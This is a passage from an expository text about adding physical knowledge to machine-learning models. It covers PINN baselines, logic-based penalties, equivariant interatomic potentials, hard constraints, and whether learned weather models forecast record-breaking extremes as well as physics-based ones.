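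McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined such claims in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They reviewed 76 articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids and claimed to outperform a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. For example, suppose a network solves an equation in 1 second with 1% error, while a conventional program takes 100 seconds with 0.001% error. The network looks a hundred times faster, but if the program can reach 1% error in half a second on a coarser grid, the network is slower at equal accuracy.

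McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread signs that researchers leave out poor results and don't publish failed attempts. Their review covers learned solvers in general, not only PINNs, within one area of physics. It shows that most of the published comparisons cannot establish that the models are better, not that the models are useless. In a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Johannes Brandstetter, who develops such models, accepted that fair comparison was a problem and called for stronger benchmark problems.

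This also affects how to read newer results. In the battery study, the physics-informed operator took 36 milliseconds and a conventional solver took 551, a fifteenfold speedup. Judging that speedup requires knowing how long the solver takes when it only has to match the operator's accuracy. Likewise, NOVA's advantage over networks that lack the equation is weak evidence that it would beat a solver that uses the equation. Comparison with a solver matters less for the battery thermometer, which is meant to combine an equation with real readings.

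### Penalties for logical rules

Knowledge such as traffic rules has no slopes to compare, and a rule is either kept or broken. Training needs a quantity that changes gradually, so researchers convert the rule into one.

Take a network that gives each image a probability p that there is a pedestrian in the road and a probability s that the car should stop. The rule is "if there is a pedestrian, stop". Treating the two outputs as independent, the chance of breaking it is p(1 − s), and the penalty is

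−ln(1 − p(1 − s)).

This penalty is called semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy a given rule. With p = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. Raising s to 0.9 lowers it to 0.09. Lowering p to 0.1 instead has nearly the same effect, so training can reduce the penalty by making the network overlook the pedestrian. Labels that show where the pedestrians are counteract this, but researchers often apply such penalties to unlabelled images, which provide no such correction.

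Differentiable logics translate a rule piece by piece. In DL2, which Marc Fischer and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2019, "a is at most b" becomes max(a − b, 0), "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. The stopping rule can be written as "p is at most 0.5 or s is at least 0.5", which gives

max(p − 0.5, 0) × max(0.5 − s, 0).

The penalty is zero exactly when the rule holds. It is 0.12 when p = 0.9 and s = 0.2, and 0.003 when p = 0.51 and s = 0.2. The network has broken the rule in both cases, so a small penalty does not show that the rule holds, just as in physics. Other logics give different penalties for the same rule and push the weights in different directions. Emile van Krieken and colleagues compared many of these logics in 2022 and found some of the best-known ones highly unsuitable for training.

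Xu and colleagues measured how often the outputs of trained networks satisfied the rule for each of two tasks. In the first, a network had to mark the edges of the shortest path across a small grid, and the rule was that the marked edges must form a path. In the second, it had to complete a person's ranking of types of sushi, and the rule was that the answer must be a consistent ranking.

| Task and training | Single parts correct | Whole answer correct | Rule obeyed |
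|---|---|---|---|
| Path, ordinary | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| Path, semantic loss | 83% | 29% | 70% |
| Ranking, ordinary | 76% | 1% | 3% |
| Ranking, semantic loss | 72% | 14% | 55% |

The penalty led the networks to give far more fully correct answers. But they still broke the rule in 30% of cases in one task and 45% in the other, on test cases from the same source as the training examples. These were small networks from 2018, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. A program that checks each answer as the model runs could reject every invalid path.

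### When a small violation limits the error

Training balances a soft constraint against the rest of the loss. Suppose a measured braking distance is 24 metres, the formula gives 25, and the loss for a predicted distance d is (d − 24)² + λ(d − 25)². The loss is lowest at d = (24 + 25λ)/(1 + λ), which is 24.5 for λ = 1 and 24.9 for λ = 9. No finite λ gives 25, even if training finds the exact minimum. This helps when the formula may be wrong, because the measurements can still pull the prediction away from it. Engineers who are sure of a rule can build it into the model's structure as a hard constraint.

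The penalty is also an average over sampled points. An average squared violation of 0.0001 could mean a violation of 0.01 at every sampled point, or a violation of 1 at one point in 10,000 and none at the others. A small average does not guarantee small violations at the times or images between the samples, and it is even weaker evidence about those outside their range.

For some equations, mathematics can turn a small violation into a limit on the error. In the population example, let R be the largest violation at any time up to t, and suppose the network's output stays between 0 and 1. Two curves that obey the equation can then move apart by at most a factor of e in each unit of time, which leads to

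error at time t ≤ eᵗ × (error at the start) + (eᵗ − 1) × R.

At t = 10 the factor eᵗ is about 22,000, so even with an exact start, R must be below 0.0000005 to guarantee an error below 0.01. The shrinking curve has an R of about 0.02, so the formula allows an error of more than 400, which is too large to constrain a quantity between 0 and 1. At t = 2, an R of 0.0015 would be enough to guarantee an error below 0.01.

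For some other equations, errors shrink over time instead of growing. One example is du/dt = −u, where u is the difference in temperature between a cup of coffee and the room. However long the calculation runs, the error is never more than the starting error plus R, the largest violation of the equation. If the starting value is exact and the violation stays below 0.001, the error also stays below 0.001.

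Siddhartha Mishra and Roberto Molinaro proved bounds of this type for several classes of equations in space and time. The equation must be stable, meaning that small violations cause only limited errors, and the bound must account for what happens between the collocation points. Francisco Eiras and colleagues developed a way to calculate a limit on the violation over a whole region without relying on samples.

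*Global Convergence of DGM and PINN Algorithms for Solving Nonlinear PDEs* (2026) proves that, in an idealised mathematical limit of the network, training can converge only where the violation is zero. Under further technical conditions, the network is then a solution of the equation. Engineers train finite networks for a finite time, so they still have to measure the violation that remains. If an equation has several solutions, as in the hump problem, they cannot tell from zero violation which one they have.

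All these bounds measure how far the network's answer is from the equation's solution, not from what actually happens. If the braking formula assumes dry-road grip and the road is wet, a network proven to be within a centimetre of the formula's answer can still underestimate the stopping distance by 11 metres.

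## Building knowledge into the model's structure

A penalty acts only during training. In the survey *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) point out that knowledge built into a model's structure stays active whenever the model runs. Engineers pick a family of functions that all obey a known rule, and training can choose only from that family. For example, a braking distance cannot be negative, so they can let the network output any number z and use eᶻ as the distance. Since eᶻ is positive for every z, even a badly trained network cannot predict a negative distance, though it can still predict 3 metres when the car needs 30.

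### Symmetries

Many laws of physics have no preferred direction. If someone turns a molecule, the forces on its atoms turn with it and keep their strength. A function f that behaves this way is equivariant, which means that

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in a stated set, such as all rotations. Some outputs, such as the molecule's energy, should not change at all, and this special case is called invariance.

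Designers can make a model's predicted forces rotate with the atoms by choosing what the network calculates. Suppose a model adds up the pulls on an atom from its neighbours, and a network sets the strength of each pull from the distance alone. The atom sits at the origin with neighbours at (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the network gives strengths of 3 and 1. The force is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 2) = (3, 2). A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the neighbours to (0, 1) and (−2, 0). Their distances, and so the strengths, stay the same, and the force becomes 3 × (0, 1) + 1 × (−2, 0) = (−2, 3). This is (3, 2) after a quarter turn anticlockwise. The force would rotate with the neighbours whatever strengths the network gave.

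One training example therefore covers all its rotated copies. If the model learns to predict the correct force y for a molecule x, so that f(x) = y, then f(g·x) = g·f(x) = g·y, which is the correct force for the rotated molecule. If its prediction for a molecule is 5% off in one orientation, it is 5% off in all of them. An ordinary network can make a different error at every angle, and needs examples at many angles to correct them.

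The number of examples a model needs to learn a symmetry depends on the symmetry. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimate this for models of atoms. They assume that neighbours up to 4 ångströms away matter (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that the model must detect shifts of 0.1 ångström. Learning rotations then takes about 4π × 4² / 0.1² ≈ 20,000 rotated copies, some of which a large dataset can supply by itself. Learning mirror symmetry takes only two copies. The model's output also should not depend on the order in which a file lists the atoms, but 30 atoms can be listed in about 2.7 × 10³² orders, so designers almost always build that symmetry in.

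### Monotone networks and projections

Engineers may know only the direction of an effect, for instance that driving faster never shortens the braking distance. Designers can build this into a monotone network, whose output cannot fall when a chosen input, here the speed, rises. They can guarantee this by using activation functions that never decrease and allowing no negative weights on any path from the speed to the output. To keep a weight from being negative, the program can store any number a and use a² as the weight.

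A monotone model could not have learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients. The closest it could have come was to find that asthma has no effect. It would still have missed the true, higher risk, because that risk did not appear in the hospital records. The assumed direction must also hold over the whole range of the input. Very slow and very fast heartbeats are both dangerous, so a model in which risk only rises with heart rate would be wrong.

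Another method corrects the output as the last step of the calculation. Suppose a plant separates 100 kg of liquid an hour into two streams, and a network predicts 62 kg and 48 kg, which add up to 110. A projection layer replaces these with the nearest pair that adds up to 100. It subtracts half the excess from each, giving 57 and 43. *Pinet* (2025) describes such a layer for a wide class of constraints, including ones that change from case to case. The layer is also active during training, so the network learns to give outputs that are good after the correction.

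If the true streams are 70 kg and 30 kg, the corrected pair adds up to 100 kg, but each stream is wrong by 13 kg. The sum of squared errors still falls, from 8² + 18² = 388 to 13² + 13² = 338. For constraints like this one, projection never increases that sum if the true values satisfy the constraint. An individual estimate can get worse, though, as the first stream's did when it moved from 62 kg to 57 kg. And if the plant has a leak, the two streams should not add up to 100 kg.

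*Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) reports a real version of this example, a distillation process with nine predicted quantities and four balance equations. The projected network satisfied the equations up to the computer's rounding error and predicted more accurately than an unconstrained one. When a constraint is a curve instead of a straight line, there is often no simple formula for the nearest allowed point. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) approaches that point in repeated small steps, treating the curve as straight at each one. The paper proves that this method meets the constraint to any chosen tolerance, but only under certain mathematical conditions.

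### Traffic lights that are red and green

The driving dataset *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens when researchers enforce many rules at once. It uses 22 videos of about eight minutes each, in which people had marked road users and traffic lights with boxes. Each box has some of 41 labels, such as "pedestrian", "brake" and "left pavement". The researchers wrote 243 requirements, for instance that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. They kept only requirements that every labelled box satisfied. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", the assumption in Uber's software, because real pedestrians do not always do so.

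Six standard detectors, trained on the labels alone, broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions, whatever the confidence threshold for assigning a label. All six sometimes labelled a light both red and green. But many of the violations may have been missing labels rather than contradictory ones, especially at high thresholds, because some requirements can be met only by assigning a label. A detector that assigned no labels would break exactly two requirements, and most predictions broke about two.

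Giunchiglia and colleagues then tried a penalty during training, a correction of the output, and both together. The correction searches for a set of labels that satisfies all 243 requirements. One version changes as few labels as possible. Another is weighted towards changing labels that the detector predicts unreliably or with little confidence. The table gives the six detectors' average score out of 100, on a measure that rewards both finding objects and labelling them correctly. Of the three penalties tried, the table uses the one that did best on average.

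| Method | Average score | Meets every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged detectors | 29.57 | No |
| Penalty only | 30.25 | No |
| Correction, fewest changes | 29.30 | Yes |
| Correction, weighted by reliability | 29.64 | Yes |
| Penalty and weighted correction | 30.35 | Yes |

The penalty produced most of the accuracy gain but did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke a requirement. The correction removed every violation and barely changed accuracy. When it changed as little as possible, it made all six detectors slightly worse, because the smallest change that satisfies the requirements is often not the right one. Each method's reported result is the best of several settings, so differences of a few hundredths of a point mean little.

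An output can meet all the requirements and still be wrong. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, of which 4,985,868 meet the requirements, and nearly all of these are false for any one box. Suppose a detector assigns a red light a confidence of 0.55 for "red" and 0.60 for "green". If both labels are equally reliable, the weighted correction drops "red", and the car receives a consistent but dangerous answer. The correction also removes the contradiction, which was a sign of an error, so engineers who correct outputs should record how often they do so.

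### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI helps at first but loses in the long run to general methods that use more computing power. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. On this view, engineers should let a network discover symmetries from data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human knowledge contributed to the success of image networks, because people had designed them to treat an object alike wherever it appears in the picture. Piccinini and colleagues add that robot data are expensive to collect, so robotics has less of the data that Sutton's general methods need.

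Image recognition has since supplied some evidence for Sutton. The networks Brooks had in mind are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position. The later vision transformers do not have this symmetry built in. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the outputs of hundreds of trained networks changed when an image shifted slightly. The outputs of larger and more accurate networks tended to change less, whatever the design, and transformers were often steadier than convolutional networks. Part of the reason is that convolutional networks do not fully keep the symmetry they are designed to have. When a layer shrinks an image, fine detail can turn into a false coarse pattern, which shifts by the wrong amount when the object moves by half a pixel.

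Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024). They simulated solid objects falling and colliding, and trained two transformers to predict where the objects would be a moment later. Only one was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. With few simulations, it did much better than the ordinary transformer. But when they trained the ordinary transformer on randomly transformed copies of the simulations, and went through the data thousands of times, it did equally well.

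With practically unlimited data, however, the equivariant model's error was about half the ordinary model's at every computing budget tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The ordinary model's error fell in proportion to 1/C^0.268, where C is the number of operations, so halving that error takes 2^(1/0.268) ≈ 13 times as many operations.

That advantage may be smaller in practice. Two models that used the same number of operations could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant program used the hardware less efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues also stress that they studied only one problem, and that the largest language models of the time used about a million times as much computation as their largest training runs. The ordinary model also had some built-in knowledge. Both models ignored the order of the inputs and moved each object as a rigid whole,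 and the rigidity improved accuracy substantially.

### Molecular models with and without built-in symmetry

Chemists use learned models to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, because calculating them from quantum mechanics is slow. Only some of the leading models have symmetry built in, so the field is a fair test of the bitter lesson.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that built-in symmetry matters more as models grow. They trained four designs on up to 34 million molecular structures. With ten times the computing power, error fell by about 28% for a design without built-in rotational symmetry and by about 60% for eSEN, which treats rotations in the most detail. If those trends continued, the gap would keep widening, whereas Brehmer and colleagues found a constant ratio. Penalising the first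 design for breaking the symmetry did not change its trend. However, the designs differed in more than symmetry, and all the models were small enough to train on one graphics card.

Larger models have not followed that trend. Bigi and colleagues trained PET, a transformer with 730 million weights that has to learn rotations from data. The table compares it with models released by other groups on a benchmark of finding stable crystals. The first score combines how many stable crystals a model finds with how many of its picks are right. The second measures errors in predicted vibrations, so lower is better. The figures for UMA and ORB v3 come from *UMA* (2025). *UniFFBench* (2025) describes UMA as an equivariant network trained on half a billion structures.

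| Model | Rotational symmetry | Finding stable crystals | Vibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA-M-1.1 | Built in | 0.929 | 0.176 |
| eSEN | Built in | 0.925 | 0.170 |
| PET | Learned | 0.924 | 0.119 |
| ORB v3 | Learned | 0.905 | 0.210 |

PET also had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of a molecular benchmark, and lower force errors on five. PET needed more passes through the training data, and Bigi and colleagues averaged its crystal predictions over many rotations, which partly restores the symmetry after training. Even so, the simple prediction that designs without built-in symmetry will fall further and further behind looks wrong. The ordinary design that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested was probably just weaker than PET.

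Models with equal scores can behave differently, as the copies of ResNet-50 did. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) put 64 models through fourteen tests of properties that any correct model must have. On rotations, most designs with the symmetry built in scored above 0.98 out of 1, while PET and ORB scored close to 0. The scale is so strict that a deviation of 0.001 lowers the score to 0.37 and one of 0.008 lowers it almost to 0, so a score near 0 does not mean that the forces are badly wrong. UMA's versions scored between 0.65 and 0.91, perhaps partly because they calculate with fewer digits.

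Small deviations can still change a result. Titanium atoms can form a cubic crystal that is perfectly balanced but unstable. In an equivariant model, the forces in this crystal are exactly zero, so a search for the most stable arrangement that starts there doesn't move. With PET, slight asymmetries led the search to a different, stable structure. Bigi and colleagues think this may even be useful, since the first structure was unstable, but a chemist who wants to study that structure has to impose its symmetry separately.

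Energy conservation is harder to learn than rotation. Engineers can teach a model rotation by training it on rotated copies of the training examples, but Bigi and colleagues know of no simple equivalent for energy conservation. If a model's forces do net work on an atom that travels around a closed loop, a simulation can create energy from nothing. To prevent this, designers can have the network predict only the energy and calculate the forces from its slope. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times faster but doesn't guarantee that energy is conserved. ORB v3 comes in both versions, with the same main network. On Hänseroth and Dreßler's measure of energy conservation, the version that predicts forces directly scores 0.21 and the version that calculates them from the slope scores 0.82. Models that predicted forces directly often did worse in later calculations despite equal or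 better test scores.

Handling rotations exactly takes a lot of computation when a model represents fine angular detail, so designers of models with built-in symmetry cut the detail off at some level. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, show how this can limit predictions for atoms in a gold crystal. Each atom's neighbours are arranged so evenly that a model limited to coarse detail can hardly tell them from a uniform shell. Such models could not fit the finest parts of the quantity they had to predict. They fitted some coarser parts in training, but on new arrangements they often did no better than predicting zero. Abbott and colleagues found that PET's imperfect symmetry did little harm for most measurable properties.

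The laboratory that developed PET is also still working on built-in symmetry. In *Overcoming the limitations of body-ordered potentials for atomistic machine learning*, Bigi, Domina and colleagues (2026) accept that models without built-in symmetry are very competitive when data are plentiful, but present a new design that keeps it.

### When a symmetry is false or hides a clue

More data cannot correct a false symmetry that engineers have built into a model. A handwritten 6 looks much like a 9 when turned upside down. If the two shapes match exactly, a network built to give the same answer after a half turn must label both the same, so it mislabels at least one. Designers can sometimes make a false symmetry true by adding an input. Gravity makes objects fall in one particular direction, so Brehmer and colleagues gave their models that direction as an input and rotated it with the scene.

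Building a true symmetry into a model can also lower its accuracy. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, studied ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of objects such as chairs. A chair is still a chair upside down, but the collection shows objects in standard orientations, which help identify them. A classifier built to ignore orientation can't use that clue.

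| Network | Objects in standard positions | Objects turned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on standard positions | 78% | 17% |
| Trained on random rotations | 62% | 62% |

A network with built-in rotational symmetry scored 60% on objects in standard positions, lower than a network that fails when the objects are rotated. An ordinary test uses standard positions, so it would favour the second network.

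Lawrence and colleagues test whether a dataset has preferred orientations by training a second network to tell the original examples from randomly rotated ones. If the dataset has none, the network can do no better than 50%. It reached about 94% on ModelNet40 and about 90% on a set of small molecules. Yet for the molecules, an equivariant network cut the error in predicting the dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly charge is spread, by more than half. The molecules' orientations were almost unrelated to the dipole moment, so the network lost little by ignoring them. For objects like those in ModelNet40, the right network depends on how the objects will be oriented in use. A robot that picks parts out of a bin needs the network trained on random rotations, while a scanner in a furniture shop, where the chairs stand upright, does better with the one trained without them.

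## Learned and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting can directly test the claim that models without built-in laws fail beyond their data. Forecasters now run models that solve the equations of physics alongside models that only learn from past weather, and every year brings temperatures and winds that break local records.

A numerical weather model, the physics-based kind, divides the atmosphere into boxes, as climate models do. It calculates how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new state. One of its equations describes heat carried by the wind. In one dimension it is

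∂T/∂t = −u ∂T/∂x,

where T is temperature, u is wind speed and x is distance in the direction of the wind. If a wind of 10 metres per second blows from a place 100 km away where the air is 2°C warmer, the temperature rises by 0.0002°C a second, or 0.12°C in ten minutes. The equation works the same way at 15°C and at 45°C, so nothing changes when the temperature passes the local record. Numerical models also contain approximate formulas for processes smaller than a box, such as clouds. Scientists tune these to past weather, so even a physics-based model may be less reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

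A learned model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from past states. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes the global weather at two times six hours apart and predicts the weather six hours after the second (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026, *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*). It then takes its own output as input, so a ten-day forecast needs 40 steps. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GraphCast contains no equations of motion, but it learns from them indirectly because ECMWF uses a numerical model to fill the gaps between observations.

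### The test on records

In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed numerical forecast. They took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, for each calendar month and each patch of land up to 28 km wide. Anything beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring patches count separately, so one heatwave can produce thousands of records.

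Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most ranges, and all three learned models forecast wind better. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every range. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank beyond five days. The learned models forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and they predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

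The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation and behave as if they had a "soft" cap near the highest value in their training data. Zhang called this cap an "implicit ceiling" in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*.

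A record lies outside the historical range for its place and month, but may still lie well inside the range of the training data as a whole. London first reached 40°C in July 2022, but a global model trained on ERA5 has many examples of 40°C from the Middle East. The test therefore partly measures whether a model can apply what it learned in one place to another, which is easier than forecasting weather that has never occurred anywhere.

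### Why squared error mutes extremes

The errors that Zhang and colleagues found can arise without any failure to extrapolate. Suppose a certain weather pattern leads to 36°C on 80% of occasions and 42°C on the other 20%, and the local record is 40°C. Nothing in the data available beforehand shows which it will be. If a model predicts c, its expected squared error is

0.8(c − 36)² + 0.2(c − 42)².

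The expected squared error is lowest at c = 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 42 = 37.2, the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given the model's inputs. The error there is 5.76, compared with 28.8 for a prediction of 42. A model trained on squared error, as GraphCast is, therefore learns to predict 37.2°C every time, a temperature that never occurs in this example. On record days, that prediction is 4.8°C too low. Pangu-Weather and FuXi are trained on absolute error, which favours the median, here 36°C.

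A model with this fault can still never predict a 42°C day here, however many its training data contains. If the chance of 42°C rises to 60%, its prediction rises to 39.6°C, so a forecaster who knows about the fault can still get a warning from it. If a model cannot extrapolate, its output stops rising, or rises wrongly, once conditions go beyond its training examples, and nobody can recover the warning from it. The first fault requires a different training objective or a correction afterwards, while the second requires new data or knowledge.

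Both faults make forecasts too mild on record days, and both can make the error grow with the margin by which the record is broken. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too low, on average, on days selected because the outcome was extreme, and that selecting more extreme days never reduces this bias.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues counts against the idea that missing examples fully explain the poor forecasts of records. They tested a second version of GraphCast that, by their account, was trained further on ECMWF's analyses from 2016 to 2021. This version also did worse than HRES on records, even though those years include 2020, the year of the main test.

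But averaging does not explain the whole result either. A numerical model could forecast either 36°C or 42°C with the right frequencies but have no information about which will happen. On the days that reach 42°C, it would be exactly right one time in five and 6°C too cool otherwise, so its root-mean-square error would be √(0.8 × 36) ≈ 5.4°C, worse than the averaging model's 4.8°C. HRES beat GraphCast on records, so it must have had better information, a general tendency towards more extreme forecasts, or an easier test.

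### Which version of the weather counts as true

For temperature, much of the difference came from the choice of reference data. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather when a forecast starts. This is common practice because it avoids penalising a model for differences between the two datasets. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and checked every model against both datasets. The table gives the root-mean-square error of two-day forecasts on record days, in °C for temperature and metres per second for wind.

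| Records | HRES, against ERA5 | Learned models, against ERA5 | HRES, against ECMWF's analysis | Learned models, against ECMWF's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.27 | 1.42–1.48 | 1.16 | 1.80–1.90 |
| Cold | 2.51 | 1.91–2.26 | 1.38 | 1.68–1.86 |
| Wind | 1.35 | 1.50–1.60 | 1.01 | 1.48–1.60 |

When each model is compared with its own preferred dataset, as in the original study, HRES does better on heat, with 1.16 against at least 1.42 for the learned models. When all are compared with ERA5, the learned models do clearly better on both heat and cold. HRES does better on wind in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also compared all the models with ECMWF's analysis, and HRES again did best, as it does on the right of the table.

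Scoring forecasts only on record days can also mislead, because it rewards a forecaster who predicts a record every day and ignores the false alarms on other days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, and Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, designed their test to avoid it. For each place, they used the weather that had followed each forecast value to turn the single number into a set of probabilities, assuming only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. In the example above, "37.2°C" would become "a 20% chance of 42°C". They then scored the probabilities of values beyond the record on all days, so that false alarms counted as well as misses.

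On this measure, GraphCast beat HRES for monthly records of pressure, temperature, wind and rainfall at every range from one to ten days, so the averaged forecasts had kept a lot of information about extremes. But Biegert and colleagues fitted the probabilities to the same 2020 data that they used for scoring, so their results show what a forecaster could ideally extract from each model. In a parallel study of 2022, they started all the models from the same analysis and checked them against it, and found that HRES was best at short ranges.

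### Forecasts that give probabilities

In June 2026, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reported that Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke suspected similar limits in newer learned models that produce a range of possible futures, even though these models should do much better on records if averaging is the main fault.

Numerical forecasters have long produced a range of forecasts by running their model many times from slightly different starting points. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and ECMWF's has 50. GenCast and WeatherNext 2, both from Google, learn to generate ensembles directly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compared them with ECMWF's ensemble on record heat over land in 2022. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference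 between the forecast probability of a record and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none).

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles beat the physics-based one at every range from 12 hours to five days. A simple correction based on the physics-based ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019 made it miss as few records as the learned models did, but it still had worse Brier scores because it predicted records too often.

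The choice of dataset also matters. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's analysis, which WeatherNext 2 had been trained on. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The two datasets each contain more than 600,000 record cases for 2022 but share only about 317,000. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check. Against these, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead.

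Wessel and colleagues also defined records by the years up to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data through 2021, so some of their records were not new to it. Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the baseline to 2021. They tested how WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast and two other learned ensembles perform as the weather moves further past the old record. For heat records two days ahead, the four improved on ECMWF's ensemble by 18–34% on a score that counts only errors beyond the threshold. The improvement was 55–62% when the threshold was two standard deviations past the record, with the standard deviation measuring how much that month's maximum varies from year to year.

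Only 28 cases in the data were that extreme, so the growing advantage is weaker evidence against an implicit ceiling than it looks. Most of the gain came from days without such heat, when ECMWF's physics-based ensemble gave more false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 did about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on a score for the whole range of temperatures. The evidence for extreme cold is better, with 203 cases two standard deviations past the record. On those, WeatherNext 2's error beyond the threshold was 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for the physics-based ensemble. Wind results were mixed, and the small GenCast was worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout.

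These results show that a model without built-in physical laws does not necessarily fail beyond the local record, but they are much weaker evidence about weather far beyond that record.

### Removing the strongest storms

Researchers can test extrapolation more directly by removing extreme events from the training data. In 2025 Qiang Sun and colleagues trained two versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model developed at Nvidia. One was trained on all the ERA5 weather from 1979 to 2015, and the other on the same data without category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones (sustained winds above about 178 km/h). They tested both on category 5 storms (winds above about 250 km/h) from 2018 to 2023.

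The two versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. The version trained without strong storms could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately and made them too weak. Averaging can't explain the difference, because both versions had the same training objective. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that a learned model can fail to extrapolate from weaker events to stronger ones.

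Sun and colleagues also trained versions of FourCastNet on data that left out strong storms from only one ocean basin, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that basin, so FourCastNet could apply what it had learned from strong storms in other basins. Something similar may have happened in April 2024, when GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall well. Many local records may resemble past weather in other places.

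Newer models still make strong cyclones too weak, even though their training data includes such storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of the positions and winds of storms in 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The researchers took the peak from each run before averaging, so averaging across runs did not cause the shortfall. A likelier cause is the ERA5 training data, which itself makes cyclones too weak. Both models had further training on ECMWF's sharper analysis, yet their winds stayed close to those in ERA5. Learned models can therefore inherit errors from their training data,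 a problem separate from averaging and from failing to extrapolate.

### Rain, larger departures and warmer climates

How well learned models forecast extreme rain remains largely unsettled. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), the atmospheric scientist Kyle Hilburn called this omission an important gap. Biegert and colleagues found that GraphCast did well on record rain, but that result depends on the same ERA5 data. Almeida and colleagues built ensembles by slightly changing the starting conditions of three learned models, and these captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain.

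Weather that breaks records by a very large margin is too rare to test in a single year. The 2021 heatwave in north-western North America broke local records by up to 5°C. In the 2022 data used by Van Velthoven and colleagues, only four cases of heat over land were more than 2.5 standard deviations past the record, and none was more than three. An experiment like Sun's, retraining a probabilistic model without the worst heatwaves, would be more informative than another year of ordinary records. Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments of this type.

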